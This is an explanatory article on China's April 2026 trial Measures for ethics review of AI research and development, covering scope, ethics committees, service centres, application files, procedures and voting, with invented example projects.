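# China's 2026 trial measures for ethics review of AI research and development

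## What China issued in April 2026 and what it builds on

The Measures for Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) ("the Measures") are Chinese government rules on the research and development of artificial intelligence. They require a committee to examine any project in mainland China that may raise ethical risks, for instance to human dignity, public order or people's health. The committee can approve the plan, send it back for changes or refuse it. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must comply. Ten central bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued the Measures in spring 2026.

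### The document and its dates

The official number is MIIT Lianke [2026] No. 75, in which "lian" marks a joint document and "ke" the ministry's science and technology department. Ten bodies signed the covering notice, which is available in English in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026). MIIT is listed first, followed by the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body), the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs, the National Health Commission, the People's Bank of China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator), the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. MIIT leads on the ethics of AI, while MOST coordinates ethics supervision across all the sciences.

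*清风物语* (2026), a staff bulletin of the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, contains the full Chinese text of the measures. The measures have 37 articles in six chapters: general provisions, services and promotion, the bodies responsible, working procedures, supervision, and supplementary provisions. Working procedures take up 17 of the articles. An annex lists three kinds of AI development that need a second review by outside experts.

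Sources give different dates for the Measures because they refer to different events. The ten bodies signed the notice on 20 March 2026, MIIT published it on 2 April, and the state news agency Xinhua announced it a day later in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Article 37 puts the Measures in force "on issuance", which the Institute of Physics reprint dates to 20 March. Read literally, the Measures therefore took effect thirteen days before the public could see them. They have no transition period and do not address projects already under way. These gaps matter less because general rules of 2023 had already made ethics review compulsory for much of the same work.

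### What ethics review is

In an ethics review, people outside a project read its plan and judge its risks before the work starts. The practice comes from medicine. Before a hospital tests a drug, a committee asks how the doctors will recruit patients, what they will tell them, and who will pay if someone is hurt. China has separate review rules for medical and life-science research on humans. *解读《涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法》发展负责任研究与创新* (魏 and 许, 2024) treats such review as one of several safeguards of responsible research.

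The medical model of ethics review only partly fits AI. For example, a university laboratory might plan software that decides on its own when a delivery robot may cross a road. The people at risk would be pedestrians who encounter the finished robot, not patients who signed a consent form. The committee would have to judge the danger to these pedestrians from the plan, by asking how the team will test the software, whether an operator can take over, and what happens in an emergency. Much of the difficulty of ethics review for AI comes from having to predict what a system will do to strangers, which is harder than protecting a known group of volunteers.

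Under the Measures, an ethics committee inside the institution that runs the project normally reviews it. If the institution has no committee, or its committee cannot do the review, the institution commissions a service centre, an outside body set up with official backing.

### From norms to procedure, 2021 to 2023

China took its first step towards this system on 25 September 2021, when the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, a state advisory body, published ethical norms for AI. The norms set six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and human control, which means that people keep the right to halt an AI system at any time. The Chinese text, reproduced in Sun Yat-sen University's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*, already mentions review. Under Article 10, developers should examine their own work, and under Article 13 they should strengthen ethics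 review when they collect data and develop algorithms. But the text names no committee or procedure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translates Chinese policy documents, pointed out in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that the norms specify neither enforcement nor punishment. Their lasting contribution was vocabulary, much of which reappears in the six criteria that reviewers apply under the Measures.

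In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy document covering all the sciences, available in English as CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). It made each university, institute, hospital and company responsible for the ethics of its own research, and required those whose work in the life sciences, medicine or AI touches sensitive matters to set up ethics committees. It also called for high-risk activities to be listed and registered, and for outside experts to check the committees' conclusions on them. Violators could lose their funding or be temporarily barred from state-funded research. Between 2021 and 2025, the authorities were to study legislation on ethics in the life sciences, medicine and AI, and to turn important norms into laws and regulations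 "in a timely fashion".

The 2022 Opinions did not specify how a committee should handle an application. MOST and nine other bodies did so in the trial measures for ethics review in all sciences (the 2023 Ethics Measures), which they signed on 7 September 2023, published on 8 October and put into force on 1 December. According to the covering notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2023), the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, had agreed to the text. The 2023 Ethics Measures specify what an applicant files, how a committee votes, how long it may take and when a shorter procedure is allowed. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), a paper in a Chinese medical-ethics journal, singles out the list of risky activities and the re-examination by outside experts as innovations. The Opinions had already asked for both, and the 2023 Ethics Measures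 added working versions, including an annex that lists seven activities, three of them in AI.

The 2023 Ethics Measures also extended ethics review beyond the medical model. Besides research on people and on laboratory animals, CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) includes a third category for work, such as the delivery robot, that "may pose ethical risks and challenges" without directly involving either.

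Compulsory ethics review of sensitive AI research had existed on paper for more than two years before the 2026 Measures. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) calls the Measures the country's first dedicated regulations of this kind. They adapt the existing review requirements to AI, and Article 35 refers readers to the 2023 Ethics Measures for whatever they leave out. MIIT names four points that it tailored to AI: the scope, the application papers, the matters reviewers concentrate on and the conditions for the shorter procedure. The chapter on services also goes further than the 2023 text, which only proposed to "explore" specialised review centres.

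### Legal rank, and what "trial" means

Chinese legislation has a fixed order of precedence. According to the China Justice Observer, the Constitution ranks highest, followed by laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, then the State Council's administrative regulations, with local regulations and departmental rules at the lowest level. China Daily's English text of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the statute on lawmaking, covers departmental rules as well as statutes.

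The Measures are not a statute, and they probably rank below departmental rules too. A ministry issues formal rules by numbered decree. If a researcher finds no decree and the text comes from, say, a ministry's general office, the Library of Congress (2014) advises treating it as a "regulatory document", which ranks lower. The Measures were issued under a notice, without a decree. MIIT appears to have filed them among its notices, judging by the web address in SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), an analysis by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. MOST lists the 2023 Ethics Measures under normative documents on its website. This evidence is consistent but indirect, and the Library of Congress was describing a text from a single ministry's office, whereas ten national bodies signed the Measures.

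Despite their low rank, the Measures are not optional. The notice instructs provincial departments, the central bank's branches, the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other "relevant units" to carry them out. The rank does affect the Measures' legal standing. Statutes prevail over them in a conflict, and authorities must use other legislation to punish violations because, as SESEC notes, the Measures have no penalty structure of their own.

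"Trial" means that the issuers expect to revise the text, but it applies in the meantime. The 2023 Ethics Measures carry the same label and are listed as valid on MOST's site. Neither they nor the 2026 Measures have an expiry date, and the 2026 Measures cite the 2023 text as part of their legal basis. MIIT has been trying the system out in selected cities. Its vice minister Xin Guobin told reporters in August 2026 that multiple cities were being organised to carry out reviews and related services, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

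Progress has been slow on the 2022 plan to raise important norms into law. SESEC points to an October 2025 amendment of the Cybersecurity Law that added provisions on AI, including its ethical use, but the review procedure still depends on the two trial texts.

### Why the press calls it a "guideline"

Readers of English-language news may take the Measures for advice. Xinhua announced a "trial guideline", and *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), a report in the state science newspaper, uses "pilot guideline". Zhu's article uses "guidelines" in the headline and "regulations" in the first sentence.

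The word "guidelines" reflects a habit of translation, since the Chinese title uses *banfa*, "measures". In Chinese state media, Xinhua's *China releases guidelines to strengthen governance over ethics in science, technology* (2022) used "guidelines" for the 2022 Opinions, and Jiang's *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (2023), in *China Daily*, used "trial guideline" for the 2023 Ethics Measures. The same English word has therefore been applied to a Party policy paper and two sets of procedural rules with deadlines.

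Articles 4 to 8 of the Measures, on standards, services, research, publicity and training, mostly use verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "promote". From Article 9 onwards, the Measures mostly impose duties, using the verb *ying*, which the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) renders as "shall". For example, institutions must give their committees staff, premises and money, and a committee must decide within 30 days of accepting an application.

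### The 2025 consultation

MIIT released a draft for public comment in August 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the consultation as running from 7 August to 22 September. The translation in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) also dates the draft on MIIT's website to 7 August. Two legal publications, China Law & Practice's *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) and Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence A Brave New World* (2025), give 22 August instead. The earlier date is better supported because CSET took it from the ministry's page.

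The title changed from "ethics management services" in the draft to "ethics review and services" in the final text, and the provisions changed with it. The draft made institutions responsible for "AI technology ethics management services", a very broad phrase, while Article 9 of the final text makes them responsible for managing ethics review. Small firms, which would have received help with AI ethics in general under the draft, now receive help with ethics review. MIIT's published explanation gives no reason for the new title, but the change focuses the measures on one definite procedure. The general principles in Article 3 also changed. The final list omits respect for intellectual property and stronger accountability and adds the protection of privacy and security, though accountability remains among the criteria for reviewers.

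The list of issuers also changed between the draft and the final version, though exactly how is uncertain. CSET lists eleven issuers of the draft. Two of them, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the National Financial Regulatory Administration, did not sign the final version. The Ministry of Education signed the final version but is not on CSET's list. But Mayer Brown counts twelve issuers of the draft, so the ministry may have been one of them.

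The planning commission, the central bank and the internet regulator signed the AI Measures but not the general measures of 2023. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission signed in 2023 but not in 2026. The industry ministry took over the lead from the science ministry.

### MIIT's reasons for acting

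The science and technology department of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) gave its reasons for the Measures on 10 April 2026 in an explanation for the trade press, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026). It justifies them partly as carrying out the 2022 Opinions, the 2023 Ethics Measures and a July 2024 call by the Party's Central Committee for stronger governance of science ethics. It also says that AI is spreading quickly through the economy and that risks such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes have become more prominent.

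The department's remaining arguments concern industry. It says that companies lack technical means for handling ethical risks, that standards are incomplete and that tools are scarce. The chapter on services should remedy this and lower compliance costs for smaller firms. The title of the explanation links ethics governance to the "high-quality development" of industry, and Article 1 of the Measures lists the healthy development of the AI industry among their purposes. MIIT gives no figures on how many AI projects committees had reviewed since December 2023, or with what result. Its argument for a separate AI text therefore rests on the nature of the technology and on Party policy, without evidence of how the general rules had worked.

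In the same explanation, MIIT divides a project's path into seven steps. The time limits below come from the Measures and are in calendar days unless the Measures specify working days.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Project leader | Files the plan, a risk assessment and a signed commitment with the ethics committee or service centre |
| Acceptance | Committee or centre | Decides whether to take the case and chooses the general, simplified or emergency procedure |
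| Review | Committee or centre | Examines the project against the six criteria |
| Expert re-examination, for listed projects only | Panel that a provincial or central department organises | Checks the first opinion and replies within 30 days |
| Decision | Committee or centre | Approves, asks for changes and a new review, or refuses, normally within 30 days of acceptance |
| Appeal | Applicant | Objects within 3 working days; a well-founded appeal brings a new decision within 7 working days |
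| Follow-up review | Committee or centre | Checks the approved project, generally at least every 12 months, or every 6 for listed projects |

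## Which projects need review, and who carries it out

Article 2 of the Measures defines which projects they cover, and Articles 9 to 12 set out who reviews those projects. Commentators disagree about how much Article 9 requires of an ordinary AI company.

### What Article 2 covers

Article 2 applies to AI research, technical development and similar work in mainland China if it may create ethical risks, whether for people's dignity, lives or health, for public order, or for the environment and sustainable development. In the Chinese text from the Institute of Physics, the lists of activities and risks both end in *deng* ("and so on"), so a committee could add an unlisted risk, such as harm to workers' livelihoods.

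The word "may" in Article 2 sets a low bar for review. The Measures contain no threshold for model size, computing power or number of users. Article 19 provides a shorter procedure for projects whose risks do not exceed those of daily life, which implies that Article 2 can cover such projects.

Article 2 is less clear about the use of finished systems. Neither the draft nor the final version mentions application, although Mayer Brown summarised the draft as applying to "research, development and application". Both versions name research and development, but their lists are open-ended. A shop that installs a supplier's chatbot is probably not covered.

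Chongqing defines the scope of review much more broadly. The city's science and technology bureau issued *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), a guideline for applying the 2023 Ethics Measures. The guideline, in force since February 2025, adds a category for the management, development, supply and use of AI, including sales and procurement. Read literally, it would require a Chongqing research institute to get ethics approval to buy a translation program, which is surely not the intent. The guideline offers only "general guidance", but Article 34 of the Measures allows provincial departments to write their own detailed rules, so local differences of this kind may persist.

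Article 2 also covers any other activity for which laws, administrative regulations or national provisions require an AI ethics review. The 2023 Ethics Measures have a similar clause. The law firm Zhong Lun's guide, *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, lists the rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis (software that generates or alters images, sound and video) among those the 2023 clause refers to. Both sets of rules require providers to maintain arrangements for ethics review.

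For many AI teams, the 2023 Ethics Measures matter more. Article 2 of the Chinese text requires review of research that tests, surveys or observes people, or that uses their personal data. This requirement does not depend on whether the research "may pose" a risk. A team that trains a model on personal data therefore cannot avoid review by arguing that the model is harmless.

### The project leader judges first

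Under Article 9 of the 2023 Ethics Measures, which CSET has translated, the leader of every scientific or technical project must assess its ethical risks. If the assessment places the project within the scope of the rules, the leader applies for review. The first judgement about whether a project needs review is therefore made by someone who wants it to go ahead.

The organisation's ethics committee has some influence over that judgement. It writes the assessment method, advises staff on using it, and decides whether a project belongs on the re-examination list. A leader who is unsure can ask the committee or simply submit an application, since under Article 13 of the Measures the committee or service centre decides whether to accept it. But no article expressly gives the committee the power to decide how Article 2 applies, and the appeal in Article 16 concerns the outcome of a review. Outside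 the organisation, MIIT and the other departments have the power to interpret the Measures.

Filing is the safer choice, because a needless application takes a few weeks, whereas running a project without a required review is a violation under Article 47 of the 2023 Ethics Measures. The process is weak when a project leader sees no risk and files nothing, because the committee may never learn of the project unless the organisation makes staff hand in every assessment. Neither text requires organisations to do this.

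An organisation without a committee has a further problem, because Article 9 makes the committee responsible for writing the method. 周, 孙 and 周 read the 2023 text as requiring research institutions to establish one. An organisation without a committee could presumably get help from a service centre, since centres also give advice.

### Foreign firms, open-source developers and people without an employer

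The scope depends on where the work happens. The Measures cover a foreign company's laboratory in Shanghai, but not a Chinese company's laboratory in Singapore or a laboratory in Hong Kong. A translator's note in CSET's version of the draft explains that *jingnei*, "within the borders", excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

The Measures do not make ethics approval a condition of sale. A foreign firm that trains a model abroad and then sells it in China does no research or development on the mainland, so the Measures alone do not require it to file anything. SESEC nevertheless tells European firms that ethics compliance is becoming an important part of market access in China, particularly for riskier applications. That is fair advice for a firm that adapts its product on the mainland or has to register an algorithm there.

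The Measures do not specify whether a cross-border project's location depends on its people, data or machines. If engineers in Beijing adjust a model that runs on servers in Frankfurt, a cautious firm would treat the project as located in China. For joint projects, Article 12 of the 2023 Ethics Measures requires the partners to pass the ethics reviews that each partner's country prescribes.

The Measures do not exempt open-source developers, who publish their code or models for anyone to reuse. The Measures mention open-sourcing only in Article 6, which promotes the sharing of datasets for ethics review. The review procedure is hard to apply to international groups of volunteers because it assumes a project leader and, normally, an organisation behind the leader, and such groups may have neither. Article 18 allows collaborating organisations to recognise each other's reviews, but it does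 not help a group of individuals. Someone who downloads a published model and retrains it for a new purpose would seem to start a new project, which needs its own risk assessment.

Article 12 of the AI Measures requires people with no employer to commission a qualified service centre. The 2023 Ethics Measures already covered them, which 周, 孙 and 周 point out was new, but required them to commission another institution's ethics committee. The AI Measures name only service centres. English readers can easily miss the 2023 provision because CSET's translation of Article 13 of the Ethics Measures refers to an organisation that "has no personnel", while the Chinese phrase, *wu danwei renyuan*, means people without a work unit.

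An employee who builds a model at weekends doesn't fit either of the two cases, because she has a work unit but the project doesn't belong to it. Neither text addresses this situation, and it would be prudent for her to ask her employer's committee first.

### Must every AI developer have a committee?

According to Geopolitechs, "all universities, research institutions, and companies engaged in AI development" must establish ethics committees. Most English-language accounts say the same, including CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) and SESEC's. Zhong Lun had already read the 2023 Ethics Measures this way, telling clients that companies in fields such as AI are legally required to set up a committee.

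The Chinese wording is narrower. Article 9 of the Measures requires organisations engaged in AI to set up committees *in accordance with* Article 4 of the 2023 Ethics Measures, which has a condition attached. The August 2025 draft had a different condition, which *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (*Xinmin Evening News*, 2025) quotes in Chinese.

| Text | Which organisations must set up a committee |
|---|---|
| 2023 Ethics Measures, Article 4 | Those working in life sciences, medicine, AI and similar fields whose research touches ethically sensitive areas; others may set one up if they need it |
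| Draft of August 2025, Article 9 | Those that "have the conditions" (*you tiaojian*) to do so |
| The Measures, Article 9 | Those engaged in AI, following "the relevant requirements" of Article 4 of the 2023 text |

The best evidence for the broad reading is that the drafters deleted the draft's condition. The AI safety organisation Concordia AI notes the deletion in its newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) and translates the condition as "where conditions permit". On this reading, the duty has become stricter and now binds everyone. But the drafters also added the reference to Article 4, which brings in a different condition. Concordia AI does not discuss this addition.

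If "relevant requirements" covered only how an organisation sets up its committee, the reference to Article 4 would add almost nothing, because the next sentence of Article 9 repeats the rules on staff, premises and funding in full. A defender of the broad reading could still argue for this interpretation, since it is grammatically possible and Article 4 also deals with those subjects.

Article 12 also supports the narrow reading. It sets out what project leaders should do when their organisation "has not established" a committee, and does not treat the absence as a breach. Under MIIT's explanation of the Measures, applicants go to their own committee or to a service centre, and the explanation does not state that every developer needs a committee. Accounts of the 2023 text from outside the legal profession also read the condition literally. Jiang reported that an institution working in AI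 needs a committee if its research subjects are "ethically sensitive".

The narrow reading is therefore better, but it leaves companies with the term "sensitive areas", which nobody has defined. Han Kun's *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023), a law firm's commentary on the 2023 Ethics Measures, complained that the fields in question are vast and still growing, and that companies need a clearer boundary to know whether they must act. It suggested asking whether a company works in a sensitive area and also has a considerable need for review. The second test is sensible but does not appear in Article 4. Chongqing's guideline repeats "sensitive areas" without explaining it.

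A regulator might decide that all AI research is sensitive, and the two readings would then have the same result. That would be an odd use of Article 4, which applies the sensitivity test to organisations that already work in AI. Projects on the re-examination list almost certainly count as sensitive. For other projects, a company has to make its own argument about whether the work is sensitive.

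Under the draft, whether an organisation had to have an ethics committee depended on its means. A rich company needed one even if its AI work was routine, and a start-up with five employees did not. Under the final text, the duty depends on the subject of the research, so the rich company may no longer need a committee if its projects are routine, while the start-up now needs one if it works on something sensitive. Article 12 lets the start-up send its project to a service centre in the meantime, but this probably does not release it from its duty under Article 9 to have a committee.

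Some companies will set up an ethics committee regardless of which reading of the measures is correct. Zhong Lun reports that a functioning committee has become "a vital assessment criterion" for firms hoping to register their algorithms.

### Who sits on a committee

Article 10 of the Measures refers to Articles 5 to 8 of the 2023 Ethics Measures for most details about the committee. A committee has at least seven members, including a chair and several deputy chairs. SESEC gives the minimum as five, but that is the number who must attend a review meeting. Members serve terms of up to five years and can serve again. They must include people of different genders and people from outside the organisation, and in ethnic minority areas someone who knows local conditions. The Measures add that the committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

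Besides judging applications, the committee trains members and research staff, advises project leaders on their risk assessments, and receives complaints. The same people may therefore help a team describe its risks and later decide whether the description is adequate, which is hard to avoid in a small organisation.

Members must act independently and impartially, attend training, maintain confidentiality, and withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. The 2023 Ethics Measures leave the details to each committee's charter. Under Chongqing's guideline, every member and outside adviser declares conflicts for each project, the committee keeps a written record, and a member with a conflict leaves both the discussion and the decision.

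Besides funding and staffing its committee, the organisation must take "effective measures" to protect the committee's independence. Their effectiveness is doubtful, because the organisation also pays most of the members. The rules require outside members but do not specify how many, so a committee of six employees and one outsider would comply. Decisions need two-thirds of the members present, so the outsider could not block one. Neither text prevents a head of research from chairing the committee or specifies who appoints and dismisses members. The rules also do not treat a salary from the developer as a conflict of interest, and if they did, hardly any in-house committee could sit.

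Article 9 encourages, but does not require, qualified organisations to have their ethics management certified. The 2023 text also encouraged this. Han Kun observed that certification could help with doubts about whether a committee is competent.

### Service centres

Article 11 allows provincial departments responsible for AI ethics and central government ministries to set up service centres. They do so by "relying on" an existing organisation, so a centre might be part of a research institute or a university. Each centre needs capable full-time staff and formal rules of procedure. It can review projects on commission, carry out expert re-examinations, and offer training and advice. Concordia AI reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, intends to explore setting up its own centre.

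Provincial departments and ministries can set up centres and also supervise them. Under Article 23, they may hire a centre to re-examine a high-risk project. The draft gave them the same power but did not stop them from hiring the centre that had done the original review, so a centre could have checked its own opinion. Article 11 of the final measures bars a centre from providing both review and re-examination for the same project.

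The ban is useful but quite narrow. It does not prevent a centre from advising a company on its application and then reviewing that application. Two centres could also re-examine each other's cases for years, and each might hesitate to embarrass the other. The department that organises the re-examination would have to watch for this under its general power of supervision in Article 11.

Under Article 14, a centre "may refer to" the rules for committees when it organises a review, so it is not strictly bound by the requirement to have seven members, including at least one outsider. This matters less than it would for an in-house committee, because everyone at a centre is an outsider to the company that applies.

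### Choosing between a committee and a centre

Under Article 12, an organisation's own committee reviews its projects if it is capable of doing so, and a centre reviews only those the committee cannot handle. This leaves the organisation little room to shop around for a lenient reviewer, although the Measures do not specify who decides that a committee cannot handle a project. Organisations outside the sensitive areas have more choice, because they can decide whether to set up a committee at all.

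Cost probably determines whether a small company with one or two projects a year sets up its own committee or uses a centre. A committee requires seven qualified people, support staff, regular training and an annual report, even if it receives no applications. A centre works case by case, although the Measures do not regulate its fees. Large developers have more reason to set up a committee because they can spread its fixed costs over many projects. Chongqing's annual reporting form for organisations includes their ethics committee's budget, so that city, at least, may eventually have data on what committees cost.

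An in-house committee knows the organisation's data and its engineers' habits, and can call a colleague when a document is unclear, but it may struggle to find an ethicist or a lawyer who understands machine learning. A centre's full-time staff should see many more projects and notice when a company's safeguards are weaker than those elsewhere. How much this improves their decisions would have to be measured, and ethics committees in general have a mixed record.

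Companies will worry more about secrecy, because an application describes how the algorithm works and where the data come from. Article 8 of the 2023 Ethics Measures requires committee members, including outside members, to keep technical secrets. Article 11 imposes no equally explicit duty on a centre's staff, and Article 14 allows but does not require centres to use the committee rules. A company that commissions a centre should therefore include a confidentiality clause in the contract and ask whether the centre's host institution develops competing systems.

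A centre is more independent than a company's own committee, because its staff do not answer to the managers whose project they judge. But it may depend on repeat business, and a centre that refuses too many projects could lose clients to a more accommodating one. Official supervision is the main safeguard against that, but it also gives the authorities more influence over a centre's review than they have over a company's own committee. Under Article 9, the organisation remains responsible for managing the ethics review of its own projects, whichever body carries it out.

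### Four constructed projects

The following projects are invented, and the classifications apply the text of the rules. No authority has ruled on any of them.

**A university image classifier.** A laboratory trains software to recognise eight leaf diseases from photographs taken in its own greenhouse. The team must still assess the risks, but it would probably struggle to find one that fits Article 2, and it can reasonably record this and start work. If the same laboratory trains the software on pictures of students' faces to measure their attention in class, the 2023 Ethics Measures require review because the pictures are personal data. Monitoring students this way also raises a question of human dignity. The university's committee would review the project. If the university has only a medical ethics committee, it would at least need to add AI experts to it; otherwise, the project goes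 to a service centre.

**A companion chatbot.** A company with 40 employees in Hangzhou is developing a chatbot that remembers its users' troubles and consoles them every evening. Lonely users could come to depend on it, which would put their health and arguably their dignity at risk. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentions emotional dependence among the risks behind MIIT's pilot programme. The project falls within Article 2. It is hard to argue that software designed to act on people's emotions avoids "sensitive areas", so the company should have a committee even on the narrow reading of Article 9. Until it has one, it can use a centre. Even with approval, the company would have other obligations once the product is on the market. Concordia AI describes separate rules on services that offer continuous emotional interaction, in force since July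 2026, including a ban on virtual partners for minors.

If a hospital and a software firm build a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the project is clearly within scope, because an error could delay treatment for someone who is dying. The use of patient records would require review in any case. The rules on medical research involving humans may also apply. Han Kun expected those rules and the 2023 Ethics Measures to operate side by side, with the health authorities' special provisions possibly taking precedence. Article 35 of the AI Measures similarly gives precedence to such provisions. The hospital and the firm are each responsible for their own review, but Article 18 lets one recognise the other's result. It would make sense for the hospital's committee to lead, since its members know how an emergency department works, provided that it has the AI expertise that Article 10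 requires. The committee must also decide whether the program is autonomous enough to need expert re-examination. A program that assigns patients to queues by itself is much more likely to need it than one that offers a nurse a suggestion.

**An individual's open-source model.** A self-employed programmer in Chengdu plans to adapt a published speech model so that it can imitate any voice from a ten-second recording, and to release it online for free. He intends it for people who have lost their voice to illness. Fraudsters could use it to impersonate relatives on the telephone, so it may threaten public order. It may also affect the dignity of the people whose voices it copies. Reviewers would consider his good purpose, but it does not exempt him from review. As he has no employer, he must commission a service centre to review the project before he begins, and pay whatever it charges. If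 he lived and worked in Hong Kong, the Measures would not apply to him, even though people in Chengdu could still download the model.

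## From application to decision

Articles 12 to 20 of the Measures describe the ordinary process from application to approval, and Articles 27 and 28 describe a faster one for emergencies. The worked examples below, like the earlier ones, are hypothetical.

### The application file

Article 12 requires a project plan, a risk assessment with plans for prevention and emergencies, and a signed commitment to research ethics and integrity.

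The plan lists the people, the institutions and the source of funding. It also describes how the algorithm works, the sources of the data, the testing methods, the expected product and its intended users. The August 2025 draft, in CSET's translation, required the types of data and the method of cleaning them as well. The final text requires neither, but reviewers can hardly judge bias in the training data without them, so a careful applicant will include both.

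Article 12 sets no standard for how much detail is enough, but the ethics guidance that MOST published in August 2026 for research on AI in medical imaging gives a fair idea. The guidance calls for datasets with clear sources, personal data that nobody can trace back to a patient, and repeat tests across devices, hospitals and patient groups, according to *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (刘, 2026). *科技部最新发布，规范AI医学影像研究* (刘, 2026) adds that researchers may not use synthetic data to exaggerate a model's performance or evade ethics review.

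That guideline does not apply to the Hangzhou company with the companion chatbot, but its level of detail would suit the company's plan. "Conversations from our existing users" is too vague a description of the data. A usable plan would state how many conversations the company holds, what the users agreed to, who removed the names, and whether the testers will include people who live alone.

The risk assessment is the easiest document to write badly. It must cover the risks of the expected use (the draft also listed misuse and abuse), measures for monitoring and early warning, and plans to prevent and control harm. According to MIIT's explanation, reviewers also consider whether the controls and the emergency plan are sound and workable. If the chatbot company writes only that users may become emotionally dependent and that it will strengthen monitoring, the committee has nothing specific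 to check. A better version might identify users who talk to the chatbot for more than three hours a day over two weeks, describe how the software would then shorten their sessions and suggest other help, and name the manager who can switch off the memory function. Reviewers could then judge whether three hours is the right threshold.

The commitment is a short formality. A false application is a violation of the 2023 Ethics Measures in any case.

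Article 12 introduces its list with the word "mainly", so a committee can ask for more. The 2023 list, in CSET's translation, includes earlier ethics reviews of the project, a declaration of conflicts of interest, the team's ethics training and, where relevant, consent forms. The chatbot company should expect to supply these, because its project uses personal data and so falls directly under the 2023 text.

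Chongqing's guideline includes a one-page sample application form that predates the Measures. The form has one box for risks and none for data or algorithms, so a committee that still uses it for AI projects will need substantial attachments.

The Han Kun lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, advise companies to make the review part of product design rather than a last step before launch. They suggest that a company ask at the design stage whether any function materially affects users' minds, emotions or behaviour, whether the project might be on the re-examination list, and whether the company has the technical means to intervene and trace responsibility. A team that discovers such a problem after a year of development has a strong incentive to play it down in its application.

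### Acceptance and the choice of procedure

If documents are missing from an application, Article 13 requires the committee or service centre to list all of them together. But the article sets no deadline for acceptance, and the 30 days for a decision start only after acceptance, so a committee could leave an application unopened for weeks without breaking any time limit. Applicants should therefore ask for a dated receipt. Chongqing's sample acceptance notice has a case number, a list of the documents received and the secretary's signature.

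When the committee or centre accepts an application, it chooses one of three procedures based on how likely and severe the risks are and how urgent the work is. Applicants can argue for a shorter procedure.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Cases that qualify for neither of the others | A meeting of at least five committee members | 30 days from acceptance, with extensions |
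| Simplified | Everyday risk, a small change to an approved plan, or a routine follow-up review | At least two members chosen by the chair | No separate, shorter limit |
| Emergency | Public emergencies | Set by the committee's or centre's own emergency rules | Generally 72 hours |

### The meeting and the vote

In the general procedure, the chair or a deputy chair leads a meeting of at least five members, who judge the project against the six criteria in Article 15. The meeting can take place online. The committee may invite non-voting outside advisers who have no direct interest in the project. Under the 2023 text, the committee can also require the applicant to attend and explain the plan.

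The members present must include each type of expert that Article 10 of the Measures names. It is less clear whether someone from outside the organisation must also attend. The 2023 text requires this for a valid meeting, and Article 10 refers to the older rules on a committee's membership, but its own list consists only of professional backgrounds. Five employees with the right qualifications could therefore argue that they form a valid meeting. Some institutions have added this requirement themselves. *中国科学技术大学苏州高等研究院科技伦理委员会章程* (2026), the ethics committee charter of the University of Science and Technology of China's Suzhou Institute for Advanced Research, requires members independent of the organisation doing the research to be present. The committee reviews AI projects among others.

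The Measures do not set a voting threshold, so the 2023 Ethics Measures apply, and their Article 16 requires the approval of at least two-thirds of the members present. Four members must agree when five or six are present, and five must agree when seven are present. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the threshold is based on all members present.

The two-thirds rule applies to every review decision, including a refusal. If three of five members vote to approve the chatbot and two vote to refuse it, the committee has made no decision. Neither text covers this situation. The committee would presumably ask the company for more information, extend the deadline and vote again.

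Service centres need not follow the committee rules, so a company that commissions one should ask in advance how it reaches its decisions.

### "Review again after revision"

Article 16 lists three outcomes: approval, review again after revision, and refusal. The unofficial translation by Geopolitechs gives the second as "approval after modification", but the Chinese phrase in the Institute of Physics reprint, *xiugai hou zaishen*, means "review again after revision", which is how CSET translated it in the draft. The Chinese text of the 2023 Ethics Measures confirms the difference by listing approval after revision (*xiugai hou pizhun*) and review again after revision as separate outcomes, of which the 2026 Measures include only the latter.

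A "review again" decision can delay the chatbot's launch, because the company has to change the plan, resubmit it and wait. If the committee had approved the chatbot subject to changes, the company could make them and start work. Article 16 does not specify whether a new 30-day period begins when the plan is resubmitted. The resubmitted plan also does not qualify for the simplified procedure as a "small change", since that ground only covers plans the committee has already approved.

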